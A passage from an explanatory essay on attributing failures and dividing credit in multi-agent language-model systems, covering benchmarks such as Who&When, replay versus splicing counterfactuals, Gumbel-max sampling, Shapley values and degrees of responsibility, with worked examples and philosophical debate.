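| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the automatically assembled teams, the first three methods all found the right step less often than random guessing would. Other reports of the early results are more favorable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts of the benchmark. It also says that the position of the labelled step confounds these scores, so it reports accuracy as a gain over a baseline that uses only position.

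Some of the early failures had simple causes. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and reminded the judge of the instructions the annotators had followed, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built team rose from 6% to 24%.

Later methods improved on this in two ways. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on more than 2,000 failures with known causes, and by Liao and colleagues' count it finds the right step in 20.7% of the hand-built logs and 37.3% of the automatic ones. EMFA and DeFA instead have a language model draw a graph of which steps used which earlier information, then trace errors along it to separate the step that introduced a mistake from the steps that carried it. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. DeFA names the right agent in up to 72.3% of all 184 logs and the right step in up to 52.7%. EMFA's equivalent figure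 for steps is about 45%, but EMFA ran on the older GPT-4o and DeFA on models from 2026, so the gap may not be due to the method. In EMFA's last stage, called counterfactual verification, a model only gives its opinion on whether a repair would have worked.

The best scores are much higher on a successor, *Who&When Pro*, which has 12,326 failed runs. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some step and injects one error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the result only if the injection turns success into failure. The original successful run is therefore a real counterfactual, and the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. On 300 of the text logs, DeFA found the right step up to 80.3% of the time. The simple all-at-once judge reached about 70%, compared with 15 to 18% on Who&When with the same models. Cleaner labels probably explain some of this, but the task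 is also easier, because each log has one planted error in a run that was otherwise going well, and the selection discards every error that a later agent caught.

### Replay and splicing

The definition of the decisive error says that the rest of the run unfolds after the correction. That makes it a foretracking counterfactual, and the way to test it is replay:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspect step.
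2. Put a corrected message in place of the logged one.
3. Let every agent that acts later run again.
4. Compare the new outcome with the failure.

Splicing is the non-foretracking alternative:

1. Put the corrected message into the log.
2. Keep the later messages of all the other agents as they were.
3. Recompute only what remains, which is the corrected agent's own later steps and the final result.
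4. Compare the new outcome with the failure.

Replay measures a message's total effect and splicing its direct effect. Suppose a user asks how many stations a railway line has, and the right answer is 14. The log is as follows:

- Step 1, searcher: pastes the operator's current list of 14 stations.
- Step 2, writer: "The line has 13 stations." (It skipped one.)
- Step 3, checker: "Approved, no changes."

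The system sends whatever number the checker leaves in place, so the user receives 13. The checker compares drafts with a map printed before the last station opened, but the log does not show this.

| | Writer's draft | Checker's message | Answer sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 13 | Approved, no changes | 13 |
| Replay, writer corrected | 14 | The map shows 13, changed to 13 | 13 |
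| Splice, writer corrected | 14 | Approved, no changes | 14 |
| Either test, checker corrected | 13 | The list shows 14, changed to 14 | 14 |

On replay, correcting the writer doesn't fix the result, because the checker then introduces the same mistake. Only correcting the checker fixes it, so the checker made the decisive error. In the splice, correcting the writer is enough, and the writer gets the blame because it acted first. This case has the same structure as the trainee assassin and his supervisor. As before, an engineer deciding what to fix should use the replay, and someone asking where the number 13 came from should use the splice.

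The checker is the correct label under the benchmark's definition. But an annotator who reads the log would almost certainly blame the writer, because the log shows a miscount at step 2 and nothing about the map. The annotator can't tell from the log how an agent would have responded to a message it never received.

Splicing goes wrong in a different case, when later messages copy earlier ones. Suppose a separate agent had sent the final answer in the film example. If we correct the assistant's comparison at step 16 but keep the logged answer of five, the run still fails, and splicing puts the blame on the agent that merely repeated the count. Holding that message fixed breaks Yablo's rule, because the message settles the outcome whatever anyone did earlier. Some logged messages also stop making sense next to the correction, as "13 is right" would have done in the station example. Splicing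 is still useful when the later messages are reactions such as "approved". The agent-specific effects in the sepsis simulation lie between the two tests, because they are calculated by letting one chosen agent respond while holding the others to what they did.

Agents also change files, databases and accounts, and editing a message doesn't undo those changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, distinguish editing what an agent is shown from changing what has happened. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file. If we restore the state from after the deletion and edit the log to hide it, the file is still missing, so we measure a direct effect of the message. To measure the total effect, we have to restart from before the deletion. The difference can be large. They cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9%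 of bugs when each repair began from a correct copy of the program, but 36.5% when it began from whatever the earlier repairs had left.

### Testing attributions by intervention

Ma and colleagues built DoVer to test a judge's verdict by acting on it. The system divides the log of a failed run into trials, each beginning with a new plan, and asks a language model to name the faulty step in each. It then uses that diagnosis to edit the orchestrator's plan or instruction, restores the saved state at that point, and reruns the team three times.

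A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edited instruction in at least two runs but still make little progress. Ma and colleagues tested 234 diagnoses on web-research tasks with the Magentic-One team. They validated 49, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, mostly because the agents did not follow the edited instruction. The judge's plausible account of the failure was therefore wrong in nearly half of the cases that were fully validated or refuted. The judge was GPT-4o, and a newer model might do better.

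Editing an agent's instruction doesn't always change what the agent does. In one refuted diagnosis, on a question about a train timetable, the judge decided that the web surfer had failed to find a data file. The surfer's edited instruction was to open the file, but it had already done so in the original run, so it did the same again and the team still failed. In an inconclusive case, the edited instruction was to jump to the end of an article, but the surfer had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Ma and colleagues later gave it such a tool and improved its handling of PDFs, and three previously inconclusive cases could then be solved.

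Other methods differ in what they substitute for the suspect step. *AgenTracer* labels its training data by substituting a known good action. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several small corrections, reruns everything after the step, and holds the step responsible if any correction leads to success. C3, a method surveyed in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), keeps the conversation up to a decision, samples alternative messages for one agent, and compares the outcomes. COMA does something similar for simpler agents.

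Such tests are still uncommon. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found one paper that restored a working system partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

### Why one rerun is not enough

Language models usually choose their words by sampling, so a rerun can turn out differently even if nothing has changed. Suppose that a team succeeds in 30% of reruns from some step, however we edit the message there. An edit there would still succeed in at least two of three runs about 22% of the time, and so count as validated under DoVer's rule. Under a rule like *CausalFlow*'s, which needs only one success, we would blame the step 66% of the time with three proposals. The remedy is to rerun the unedited log as well and compare the success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from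 30% to 50% at the usual 5% threshold, we need roughly 90 reruns with the edit and 90 without.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) makes the comparison without any correction. The method redraws a step from the same model with the same context, lets the run continue, and records how often the outcome is still bad. Redrawing one step also redraws every step after it, so the method can confuse a step's effect with the effects of later steps. Suppose a three-step run fails, only step 2 matters, and step 2 goes wrong 60% of the time. Redrawing either step 1 or step 2 then gives a bad outcome 60% of the time, so these rates alone can't show which of the two steps caused the failure.

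| Step redrawn | Chance that the run still fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 100% |

Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2, but only because redrawing it gives step 2 another chance. Shah therefore blames the *latest* step at which redrawing still makes a detectable difference, which here is step 2. This rule found the right step in a small artificial model with a known answer, but Shah did not test it on real failures. It also differs from the rule in Who&When, which blames the earliest step that qualifies. If an early mistake will make a run fail unless a checker happens to notice it, Who&When blames the agent that made the mistake, while Shah's rule blames the checker.

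Turning off sampling doesn't remove the noise. Shah notes that hosted models give varying outputs even when set to always choose the most likely word, because the arithmetic depends slightly on which other requests the server is handling. The tools that agents use can be random too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail, and restored each one several times in processes that started from the same random seed. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but at the two failure rates tested they differed from the original run in 9 and 20 of the 24 states. The snapshots hadn't recorded the original run's position in its stream of random numbers. When that position was restored too, all 24 matched. The experiment used no language model and the final grade never changed, so it doesn't show how often this error would lead to blaming the wrong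 agent. It does show that reruns can agree with one another and still differ from the original run.

### Fixing the random draws

If the random numbers stay the same in the original run and the rerun, any difference between the two comes from the corrected message. To do this for text, we need to separate what the model prefers from its luck. The Gumbel-max model gives every possible token a random number U, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and chooses

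next token = the token with the largest (logit + U)

The Gumbel-max method adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total, which produces each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. Once we know the noise values, nothing random is left, so we can change the message, recompute the logits and see which token now has the highest total. If nobody saved the noise values, we can infer which ones are compatible with the words in the log, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does. Reusing the original noise moves us from the intervention level of Pearl's ladder, where an ordinary rerun shows what tends to happen after a correction, to the counterfactual level, which addresses what would have happened on that occasion.

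*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two tokens, A and B, to illustrate the benefit of keeping the random draws fixed. The model gave A a probability of 0.6 and chose it. After a change in the text, A's probability is 0.7. An ordinary rerun would switch to B 30% of the time, even though the change made B less likely. With the draws fixed, the model chooses A again because A's odds have improved. This property, called counterfactual stability, prevents the accidental switches that make replay noisy.

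However, other sampling rules give the same frequencies but different counterfactuals. Suppose that a checker begins its reply with "Reject" 50% of the time, "Approve" 25% and "Ask" 25%, and that correcting the draft changes these to 25%, 50% and 25%. In the logged run, the checker began with "Ask". One simple sampling rule lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the one on which a random number falls. If we reuse the logged run's number after correcting the draft, the word we get depends on the order of the words on the line.

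| Sampling rule | First word after the correction, given that the log shows "Ask" |
|---|---|
| Line, in the order Reject, Approve, Ask | "Ask" for certain |
| Line, in the order Reject, Ask, Approve | "Approve" for certain |
| Gumbel-max | "Ask" 80%, "Approve" 20% |
| New random draw | "Reject" 25%, "Approve" 50%, "Ask" 25% |

No number of runs could distinguish the first three rules. The same problem arose in the sepsis simulation, where it was settled by assuming noise monotonicity. That assumption is harder to justify here because words have even less of a natural order than treatments. An engineer could look up which rule the software uses, but it would be strange if the blame for a failure depended on the order of a vocabulary list.

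The Gumbel-max model therefore involves a choice about how close a counterfactual should stay to the log. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the model always raises the probability of the observed token. In the example, "Ask" goes from 25% to 80%. This makes replay somewhat more like splicing, since later agents tend to repeat their logged words unless the correction changes their probabilities enough. The draws are also tied to positions in the text. Once a rerun adds or drops a word, each later draw is applied in a different context, and reusing the draws no longer means much. Shah leaves fixed draws as a future refinement because they are hard to carry across conversations that have diverged.

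### Doubtful labels and several errors

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and found the label doubtful in 14 of them, some for more than one reason. In nine logs, the team had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, an orchestrator told the web surfer to click a control that didn't exist, and the surfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered sound but only 7% of the doubtful ones. The groups are small, but a gap this wide suggests that some apparent errors by attribution methods are reasonable disagreements with the annotators.

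The annotators themselves had disagreed on about 20% of cases before discussing them. Agreement was much higher on a coarser question in *Verifying the Verifiers*, where annotators separated the agent's errors from defects in the task on a software-engineering benchmark. Their kappa was 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreeing on a single step is harder partly because "where did it go wrong?" has more than one meaning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, the first step at which the run went off course in a way that led to it, from the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented it. Since the origin can come before the decisive step, the study counts a real disagreement only when the origin comes after it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and builds its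 benchmark from several experts' views of each log, with a scoring method that allows for ambiguity.

Some failures have no single decisive step, so even perfect annotators couldn't identify one. If a searcher reports the wrong year and an analyst then fails to notice, correcting either mistake saves the run. Methods use different conventions to assign blame in such cases. Who&When chooses the searcher because it acted first, DeFA breaks the tie by how directly each step explains the failure, and Liao and colleagues use a set of rules about who is responsible for what.

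Blame is harder to assign when each error would have been enough by itself to make the task fail. Suppose the searcher reports the wrong year and the analyst, independently, uses the wrong formula. Correcting only one of these errors still leaves the answer wrong, so neither step is decisive by the benchmark's definition. This is overdetermination, as in the forest fire, so splicing doesn't help either. To assign any blame, we have to correct both errors at once and then decide how to divide the blame between the two agents.

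## How can credit be divided when components duplicate or need one another?

When two agents' errors duplicate each other, like the searcher's wrong year and the analyst's wrong formula, the effects of correcting each one alone add up to less than the effect of correcting both. When the failure happens only if both errors are present, the separate effects add up to more.

### Why single removals do not add up

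Let v(S) be the outcome when only the components in the set S operate. For a failed run, the components are the two errors, and v(S) is 1 if the run still fails when only the errors in S remain. The same values of v could apply to two attention heads that can each supply an answer alone, or to two that can supply it only together.

| | Neither | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B duplicate each other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
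| A and B work only together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing A from the complete system lowers v by v(A, B) − v(B). If A and B are duplicates, this drop is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is the drop from removing B, so the two add up to 0. If they work only together, each removal lowers v by 1 − 0 = 1, and the two drops add up to 2. Removing both components lowers v by 1 in either case.

The size of the discrepancy is easy to calculate:

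cost of removing both = cost of removing A + cost of removing B − interaction

interaction = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

For duplicates, the interaction is −1, so subtracting it from the sum of the two removal effects gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. For components that need each other, the interaction is +1, and the same calculation gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The interaction is zero when each component adds the same amount with or without the other.

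### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Game theorists call any set of members a coalition. Imagine that the components join one at a time in a random order, and that each gets credit for the change when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. For n components,

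credit of i = sum over coalitions S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of components in S. If A and B are duplicates, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. If they work only together, whichever joins last adds 1. Each component therefore gets ½ in both cases, and the credits add up to 1.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

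- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody).
- Symmetry: components that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Null player: a component that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two scores, a component's credit is the sum of its credits for each score.

In both of our cases, the total is 1 and the components are interchangeable, so any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must give each component ½. But an engineer with time for only one repair needs to know which case she is in, because one repair prevents the failure if it needed both errors but has no effect if the errors duplicate each other. The interaction distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth reporting alongside the shares.

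### Interactions among attention heads

With more than two components, we can average a pair's interaction over the coalitions that the pair might join. Suppose a system needs only one of its three components, A, B and C, to work. The interaction of A and B is −1 if C is absent and 0 if C is present, for an average of −½. Someone who only removed pairs from the intact system would see no effect, because the remaining component would keep the system working.

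The number of coalitions is a serious obstacle. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so an exact calculation would need v for 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions, or about 2 × 10⁴³. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a shortcut based on Harsanyi dividends. A coalition's dividend is what is left of its worth after we subtract the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it, so a pair's dividend is its interaction. The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of the coalition. The shortcut ignores coalitions of three or more:

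credit of i ≈ dividend of i + ½ × (sum of the dividends of all pairs that include i)

The study ran three models, including GPT-2 small, on 500 maths problems and compared heads in the same layer. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small form 66 pairs. The method values a set of heads by its entropy, which measures how varied the heads' most-attended positions are. The credits therefore divide up information, not success at the maths problems. The method prunes the heads with the lowest credit.

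The shortcut is exact for two components. Duplicates get 1 − ½ = ½ each, and components that work only together get 0 + ½ = ½ each. But it gives the wrong credit for our three interchangeable components. Each has a dividend of 1 alone and −1 in each of its two pairs, so the shortcut gives it 1 − ½ × 2 = 0 instead of ⅓. Pruning every component with zero credit would remove all three and lose a function that any one of them could have performed.

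Shapley values can be calculated exactly when there are few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single attention head's credit among three parts: the query and the key, which together determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what information it moves. Each part receives its input from either the original prompt or a contrasting one, so there are only eight coalitions. Suppose the head contributes 4 when all three parts use the original prompt, 1 when the value uses it but the query, the key or both do not, and 0 otherwise. Starting from the original prompt, switching only the query to the contrasting prompt reduces the contribution by 3, switching only the key reduces it by 3, and switching only the value reduces it by 4. These reductions add up to 10, while the Shapley values are 1, 1 and 2, which add up to the head's contribution of 4.

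### What a coalition means when components cause one another

If components affect one another, v(S) has no definite value until we say how the members of S behave when the others are missing. In our question-answering system, the writer drafted a correct answer and the checker stayed idle. We can remove the writer by substituting a wrong draft, and the checker by forcing it to stay idle. The coalition that contains only the checker then has two possible values. If the checker does what it did in the original run, it stays idle and the user gets a wrong answer, so v = 0. If it responds to the wrong draft, it repairs the answer and v = 1.

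The division of credit depends on this number. With outputs held fixed, the writer gets 1 and the checker 0. If the checker responds, the two are duplicates and get ½ each, so the checker receives half the credit for an answer it did not change. But coalitions with fixed outputs can describe states the system could never reach.

We can also choose whether absent components take a default value or respond to the components that are present. We can see the difference with the checker off, using the retriever R and the writer W. W's draft is right exactly when R finds the right document, and the default for each is failure.

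| Present components | Absent components | v(R) | v(W) | R's credit | W's credit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their actual outputs | Take the default | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Respond | Take the default | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| Keep their actual outputs | Respond | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |

If components respond when present and fail when absent, the answer needs both the retriever and the writer. If we instead supply the present component's actual output and let the absent one respond, either output is enough, because the writer can turn a good document into a good draft, and a good draft doesn't need the document. Both methods assign the same credits, even though the components need each other under the first and duplicate each other under the second.

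Causal Shapley values supply the present components' actual outputs and let the absent components respond. Researchers have used them mostly for the features of a model's input. Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If we combine the two, the retriever joins first and gets 1, and the writer gets 0 because its success follows from the retriever's. This is useful for finding where a chain of events began, but it's a poor way to judge a writer whose skill the system relies on. If present components respond and absent ones fail instead, the same order gives all the credit to the writer, because the retriever achieves nothing alone.

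### Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply the Shapley value to the successive actions of one learning agent. Actions in a sequence duplicate and need one another just as components do. The method works as follows:

1. Record an episode, with its states, actions and rewards.
2. Choose a random set of steps, and rerun the episode with new actions at those steps. A baseline policy, usually the agent's own, supplies them.
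3. At every other step, repeat the recorded action if the agent is in the recorded state. If it is in a different state, let its policy choose again.
4. Reuse the environment's recorded response wherever the state and action match the record, and draw a new one otherwise.
5. Subtract the rerun's total reward from the actual one. The difference is the worth of the set.

The reruns are foretracking counterfactuals because later actions respond to earlier changes. The credits add up to the actual reward minus the reward in a rerun in which every action is replaced.

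Suppose that a task pays 1 only if the agent makes two right choices in a row, and that its policy gets each choice right half the time. The agent gets both right. On average, replacing the first choice costs ½, replacing the second costs ½, and replacing both costs ¾. Each choice therefore gets ½ × ½ + ½ × (¾ − ½) = ⅜. If the first choice was right and the second wrong, the same calculation gives these credits:

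| Second choice | Reward | First choice's credit | Second choice's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | ⅜ | ⅜ |
| Wrong | 0 | ⅛ | −⅜ |

Step 4 assumes that luck in one situation is independent of luck in another. As with noise monotonicity, we cannot test this assumption with ordinary data. Once a rerun departs from the recorded episode, its luck is newly drawn at random, so the credits partly describe what tends to happen rather than what would have happened in that episode.

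Li and colleagues set four criteria for causal credit. An action that doesn't affect the outcome should get zero credit, and one that does should get nonzero credit. Credit should also grow with the size of the effect, and with how probable the baseline makes the alternatives against which the action had that effect. Under their method, an action that affects the outcome can still get zero credit, although they claim to meet all four criteria. For example, a light is on when two switches match, the agent always sets both down, and the baseline sets both up. Replacing either choice alone turns the light off, but replacing both leaves it on, so each choice gets ½ × 1 + ½ × (0 − 1) = 0. Their proof relies on at least one term in the average being nonzero, but positive and negative terms can cancel.

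They also argue that training on the credits leads to the same best policy as training on the reward. The example with two choices suggests some caution, because after a right first choice, getting the second one right raises the reward by 1 but raises the second choice's credit by only ¾. The other ¼ goes to the first choice. The agent still learns in the right direction, but more weakly. The proof multiplies the total credit by the learning terms of all the steps, whereas in training the last step receives only its own credit.

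In the experiments, the method worked best when rewards were noisy and few actions mattered. In one task, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and the noise was ten times as large as that effect. The method learned the right action in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO, the standard training method it builds on. It needed about a quarter as many episodes, and about half as much simulation counting the reruns.

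In another task, designed to separate skill from luck, the agent's first action led either to a branch where its last action decided the reward or to one where a coin flip did. The new method correctly gave the last action no credit on the coin-flip branch. Several of the ten older methods did as well or better when the rewards had no noise, but the new method outperformed all ten when the noise was moderate.

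A third task was a chain of 5 to 25 steps in which one wrong action ended the episode with a small reward, so every step needed all the others. Only the new method kept working on chains longer than 10 steps, and only when it also replayed the episodes in which actions had mattered most. It needed fewer episodes than the alternatives but no less simulation overall. Its performance fell on the longest chains, because random replacements nearly always break the chain and leave little to compare.

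The choice of baseline changes the credits considerably. In a small grid world, an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. All the steps get similar credit when the baseline is random behaviour, because each had to be right. If the baseline is instead a policy that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway. All these tasks are small, and the method needs a simulator that can rerun an episode from any point, so its value for large systems is untested.

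### Degree of responsibility

The Shapley value averages over every coalition. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, look only for the smallest change that would make a component decisive. Their measure builds on an early Halpern-Pearl definition of cause:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the component. If the component isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

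Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares. The Shapley value gives each supporter 1/11 in the first election and 1/6 in the second.

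Holding a variable at its actual value does not count as a change. Suzy therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 for breaking the bottle, because the outcome depends on her throw once we hold Billy's miss fixed. This counterfactual is non-foretracking, and Chockler and Halpern note that we might reject it, since Billy throws accurately and would hardly miss if she had not thrown. We would then have to suppose that he didn't throw, and that one change reduces her degree to ½.

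Engineers can read a low degree of responsibility as a sign of redundancy. If any one of three components can produce an outcome, each has a degree of ⅓, and the system can lose any two. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg's finding that replaceable helpers get lower ratings is consistent with this.

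The measure is insensitive to other differences. A voter for the winner has a degree of 1 whether the candidate wins 1–0 or 100–99, though the second win also required 99 other votes. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear 999 pounds, so it collapses. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so their definition gives each person a degree of 1, although they report ½. They suggest weighting the variables so that the larger load counts for more, but the weighted formula also gives each person 1. The Shapley value gives each ½. All these measures give the two people equal scores despite their different loads, because the outcome is only whether the porch fell.

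### Blame for groups

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first assign blame to the whole group and then divide it among the members. Because they are concerned with moral blame, they consider what the agents believed and what they would have had to give up to act differently. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects enough others to overfish, and does so too. Since each believes that his own choice makes almost no difference, a measure based on individual choices assigns almost no blame to any of them.

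Their remedy is to ask what the fishermen could have achieved by coordinating:

group's blame = reduction in the probability of the outcome × (N − extra cost) / N

The extra cost includes the effort of coordinating, and N determines how much cost counts as an excuse. We use the feasible plan that gives the highest value. If the fishermen have no common language, coordinating may take so much effort that the group bears little blame.

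Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. Suppose that any 91 of 100 fishermen could have agreed to hold back at no cost, which would have left only nine overfishing. A group of 91 or more has a blame of 1 and a smaller group has 0, so each fisherman's share is 1/100. If the agreement had cost half of N, groups of 91 or more would have had a blame of ½, and each fisherman's share would have been 1/200. The shares add up to the whole group's blame, which need not be 1. Friedenberg and Halpern defend this division as the only one with certain desirable properties, so their defence depends on how strong the case for those properties is.

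### Must the shares add up?

Efficiency is the axiom most open to dispute. Kaiserman (2021), in *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'*, argues against the assumption that every outcome has a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, like a pie. He takes the name and the basic idea from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman.

In Kaiserman's simplest case, one assassin shoots and kills a victim. In a second version, another assassin fires at the same time, and either bullet is enough to kill. The first assassin acted exactly as before, and his bullet was still sufficient for the death, so Kaiserman concludes that he is fully responsible in both versions and that the second assassin is too. If it takes both bullets to kill the victim, each shot only contributes to the death, and each assassin is less than fully responsible.

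| | Cost of removing one shot | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Kaiserman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assassin | 1 | 1 | 1 | Full |
| Two, either bullet enough | 0 | ½ | ½ | Full for each |
| Two, both bullets necessary | 1 | 1 | ½ | Partial for each |

Kaiserman's account and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility give different results in both cases with two assassins. Kaiserman accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy, because their measure gives a person less responsibility when others are also responsible. This seems only partly fair. Their numbers don't add up to a fixed total, and the assassin's degree would fall to ½ even if the second gun had gone off by accident, because a second sufficient cause lowers it whether or not anyone is responsible for that cause. A better objection is that the degree measures how close a component came to being decisive rather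 than how much it did.

Kaiserman's argument is persuasive for causal credit when each of two components fully produces the outcome. It is less persuasive when one component is a backup that never acted, because an idle checker did not produce the answer, even if it could have.

The usual reply is that some uses of credit require a fixed total. A company that divides a bonus or a repair budget cannot give the whole sum to each of two recipients. Kaiserman can accept this, because he distinguishes responsibility from what someone owes. American tort law makes a similar distinction. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time, and that either rock alone would have broken it. The owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money, and under a standard legal principle, the presence of a second cause does not reduce either thrower's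 responsibility.

Credits used as training rewards may also need to add up to what the whole plan earns. Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. The first earns 5 only if the agent completes both of its steps, and the second has two independent steps that earn 3 each. If we credit each step with the reward lost by removing it, the steps of the first plan receive 5 + 5 = 10 and those of the second receive 3 + 3 = 6. An agent that maximised its total credit would choose the first plan, which earns less. Shapley values add up to 5 for the first plan and 6 for the second, so they rank the plans correctly.

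But training signals that are never added together, such as COMA's, don't need a fixed total. In the task with two choices, a signal like COMA's would give the second choice the full difference of 1 between right and wrong, instead of ¾.

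## When does holding the other components fixed describe an impossible state?

To credit a component that shares its work with others, we often have to imagine the others missing. But if the component needs their output, it could not have operated in the situation we use to measure it.

### A coder and a tester

Suppose that a coder K writes a program and a tester T produces a patched copy of it. The user receives both versions and is satisfied if either works. Let K = 1 if the coder writes a working program, T = 1 if the tester produces a working copy, and Y = 1 if the user ends up with at least one program that works. The tester can't patch a program that doesn't exist, so

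T = K

Y = max(K, T)

In the run that concerns us, all three variables are 1.

| | K | T | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tester removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coder removed, tester responds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coder removed, tester patches the program anyway | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the coder is removed, the user gets nothing, but removing the tester doesn't change the result. The tester could make a difference only if the coder's program were missing, and then the tester would have no program to patch.

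We can still give the tester some credit by stipulating that it would have patched the program even if the coder had written nothing. The user's success would then have depended on the tester. This counterfactual is non-foretracking, because it changes the coder's output without letting that change affect the tester. We had to change one other variable to make the tester decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The Shapley value also gives the tester ½ if each component keeps its actual output when the other is absent. If the tester has to respond to what the coder provides, it achieves nothing alone, so the Shapley value gives the coder 1 and the tester 0.

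The tester depends on the coder in two ways. How much the tester's copy matters depends on whether the user also has the coder's original, and the tester can make the copy only if the original exists. Stipulating that the other components stay fixed removes the second dependence but keeps the first. In an unpublished draft, *Slavery, Causation, and Contribution*, Behrle (2024) raises this double-dependence objection about workers in an economy, and doubts that anything could justify the stipulation even if it is coherent.

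The objection is strong. Removing the coder makes the tester's copy more valuable, but it also prevents the tester from making the copy. Someone who accepts the first effect and blocks the second needs a reason for treating them differently, and wanting to give the tester some credit does not justify the difference.

The first link can distort credit even without a stipulation. Behrle argues in *Desert and Economic Interdependence* (forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*) that the difference one worker makes depends on what others achieve only together, which the others' individual contributions don't reflect. If three searchers each find the document that a summariser needs, removing the summariser loses the answer, while removing any one searcher changes nothing. Crediting each component with the difference it makes would therefore give the summariser all the credit, although it would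 have had nothing to summarise if all three searchers had failed.

### Which definitions count the tester as a cause?

The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition counts the tester as a cause. It allows a contingency in which K = 0, and the outcome then depends on T. This contingency also passes the definition's safeguard, because max(K, 1) is 1 whether K is 0 or 1.

Under the 2015 definition, we can't set K to 0 in a contingency. With K at 1, the user has a working program whatever the tester does, so the tester is not a cause. Unlike the lightning in the forest fire, the tester isn't part of a joint cause either, because the coder is already a cause alone and adding the tester would be superfluous. Hitchcock's test of active routes gives the same result. So does his looser test, because setting K to 0 would also change T, which is on the route.

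The 2015 definition gives the better answer here, but it doesn't exclude every unreachable state. For example, it allows the state in which the bodyguard's coffee contains poison but no antidote, which the assassin would never bring about. A definition that restricts which values we may hold fixed can still permit combinations of values that never occur together.

A tester who did careful work may seem to some readers to deserve more than zero credit, perhaps because its work led to improvements that Y doesn't measure. If the outcome were the number of remaining bugs, removing the tester would probably change it, and we could give the tester credit without imagining it testing a program that doesn't exist.

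### Do the equations settle the matter?

A defender of the stipulation can reply that the model still gives a definite answer, since Y = max(0, 1) = 1. Every intervention overrides an equation, so it seems arbitrary to object to this one when we were willing to suppose that Billy's accurate throw missed the bottle and that the checker ignored a bad draft.

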